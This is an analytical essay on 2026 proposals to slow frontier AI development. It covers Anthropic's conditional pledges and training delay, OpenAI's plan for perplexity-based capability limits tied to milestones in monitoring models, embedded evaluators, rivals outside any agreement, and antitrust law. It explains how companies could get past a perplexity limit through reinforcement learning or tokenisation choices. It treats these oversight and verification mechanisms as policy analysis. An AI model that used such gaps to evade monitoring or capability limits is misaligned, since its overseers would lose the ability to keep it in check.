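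On the day its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would take "as long as is necessary". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, so it sounds stronger than anything in the prospectus. But the company decides what is necessary, and outsiders could not show that it had stopped too soon.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic would do alone | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June, report | – | A pause, if frontier rivals verifiably paused too |
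| 12 September, essay | Accept embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits on pace |
| 26 October, prospectus | Accept embedded evaluators | The rest of the pacing plan |
| 19 November, listing day | Take "as long as is necessary" | – |
| 30 November, second essay | Delay one model; wait 14 days before using new ones in research | Legal limits on every frontier company |

Anthropic acted more cautiously than it had promised to. It told investors that pacing required the whole industry, but it was already slowing down a little by itself. It disclosed in the October prospectus that it had recently put off training a new model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

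When Amodei publicly announced the same delay on 30 November, saying it would last at least six weeks, Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares should have fallen if investors had thought that six weeks of caution among racing rivals would leave Anthropic with a payoff close to the 0 in the game. Part of the rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close.

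### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

More than three years earlier, in May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI improved each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. The proposal did not include a way to measure improvement. OpenAI also expected the world to need an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems.

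On 22 November 2026, OpenAI scientist Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they had reached specified milestones in understanding and monitoring AI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a company proposal on 30 November. The limits would govern how far AI could exceed human ability, and developers could raise them as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

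The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Before seeing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible one. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity would be 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. It would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so under OpenAI's proposal companies would promise not to let their models' perplexity fall below an agreed level too soon.

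Perplexity has advantages for an agreement. It is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, and anyone with access to a model can calculate it on a fixed text. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has published its progress on the measure, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

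The measure also has a serious weakness, because companies can improve a model in ways that hardly show up in its perplexity. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the agreed perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without exceeding it. This would defeat the limit's purpose and favour a training method in which models learn to pursue goals.

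Even an honest comparison requires care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a whole passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. If the first model's perplexity is 7.4, the second's is about 5.0, which makes it look much more capable. Companies could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token.

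OpenAI's proposal would partly make up for these problems by also using other evaluations. But each added test gives the companies something else to argue about, and a limit based on several tests is harder for outsiders to check than one based on a single number. The news accounts of the proposal also mention no penalty for crossing a limit. Without one, only damage to a company's reputation and the end of the agreement would discourage cheating in the two-company game.

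### Whether rivals could check on each other

OpenAI can't see what Anthropic is training and probably wouldn't trust Anthropic's own account. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would be better placed than the auditors under the White House accord to notice a secret training run, because they would be present during the work.

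Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to accept them too. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz says the companies have not given them full employee-like access, because it is expensive and exposes trade secrets. Companies have the most secrets to protect in the research that a pacing agreement would limit.

The evaluators have to convince the other companies as well as the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets part of its funding from a foundation co-founded by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1bn over five years. This doesn't show that either organisation would cover up a breach, but a rival deciding whether to hold back a product worth billions might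 not want to rely on an evaluator that Anthropic pays.

Delays are particularly hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the run begin. An evaluator could confirm the starting date, but it would be much harder to confirm that the company had intended to start earlier. An agreement should therefore limit what companies do rather than count how long they say they have waited.

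### Companies outside the agreement

The payoff of 3 for mutual care assumes that nobody else is racing, so a third company that races can make care less worthwhile for the other two. According to WPXI, Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If the Americans had a six-month lead and halved their speed while a Chinese company continued at full speed, it would catch up in a year. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, so they would catch up in about eight months if closed-model developers halved their speed.

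These estimates assume that the followers' progress doesn't depend on the leaders. If followers improve partly by copying the leaders' models, a slowdown by the leaders would slow them too. Amodei also wants to hold followers back directly, by restricting chip sales and better protecting models against copying.

Three leaders of the main American developers, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, expressed support for Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei says the American and Chinese governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful but doesn't limit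 how fast anyone develops AI.

Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. If a law required the measures that companies promise to take only if their rivals do, each American company could assume the others would comply, but the law would not cover foreign companies.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes an agreement among leading AI companies to pause as a hard case under these rules. Felstead (2026) raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause that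 outsiders could verify.

A pacing agreement can look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an existing law on joint research protects such deals only partly, and suggests that companies involve the government or ask Congress for an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had been doing for several weeks.

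Lehane may well be right about discussions. Several experts cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed out that American authorities have already said competitors may share cybersecurity information. But agreeing not to train a better model is very different from sharing information about an attack.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. By October the administration was calling the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust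 waiver. Their suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement that slows the leading companies could also limit competition between them and keep prices high.

Four consumers filed the first lawsuit within about a week of Amodei's essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI have already agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

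Schelling argued that a promise works best when it is public and precise, but public and precise statements are also the best evidence that rivals have made an agreement. Adding a penalty for breaking the promise would make it more credible, but would also strengthen the antitrust case against it. A law or an explicit exemption would largely remove this conflict for American companies. Until they have one, their lawyers will probably prefer vague statements of support.

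### An excuse to wait

Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse to pause. The arithmetic supports some scepticism. If a promise takes effect only when five rivals all hold back, and each has an independent 60% chance of doing so, the chance that it ever takes effect is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Outsiders could not tell whether a company made such a promise sincerely or because it expected never to have to keep it.

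A company can make a conditional promise more demanding by naming the rivals that matter, the evidence it would accept and the deadline for acting. "We will pause if others do" leaves out all three. A company would have a hard time explaining why it backed out of a promise that included them, such as "We will stop training above this limit within 30 days if evaluators confirm that these three companies have stopped."

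Companies can also take less demanding steps without waiting for rivals. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators on its own, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and it cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Holland & Knight describes OpenAI as pausing some training and slowing other development after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was responding at least partly to its own failure. Still, both companies slowed down while their rivals were free to race, which shows they can manage a delay of a few weeks. A condition about rivals is therefore easier to defend for a pause of a year or more than for a delay that short.
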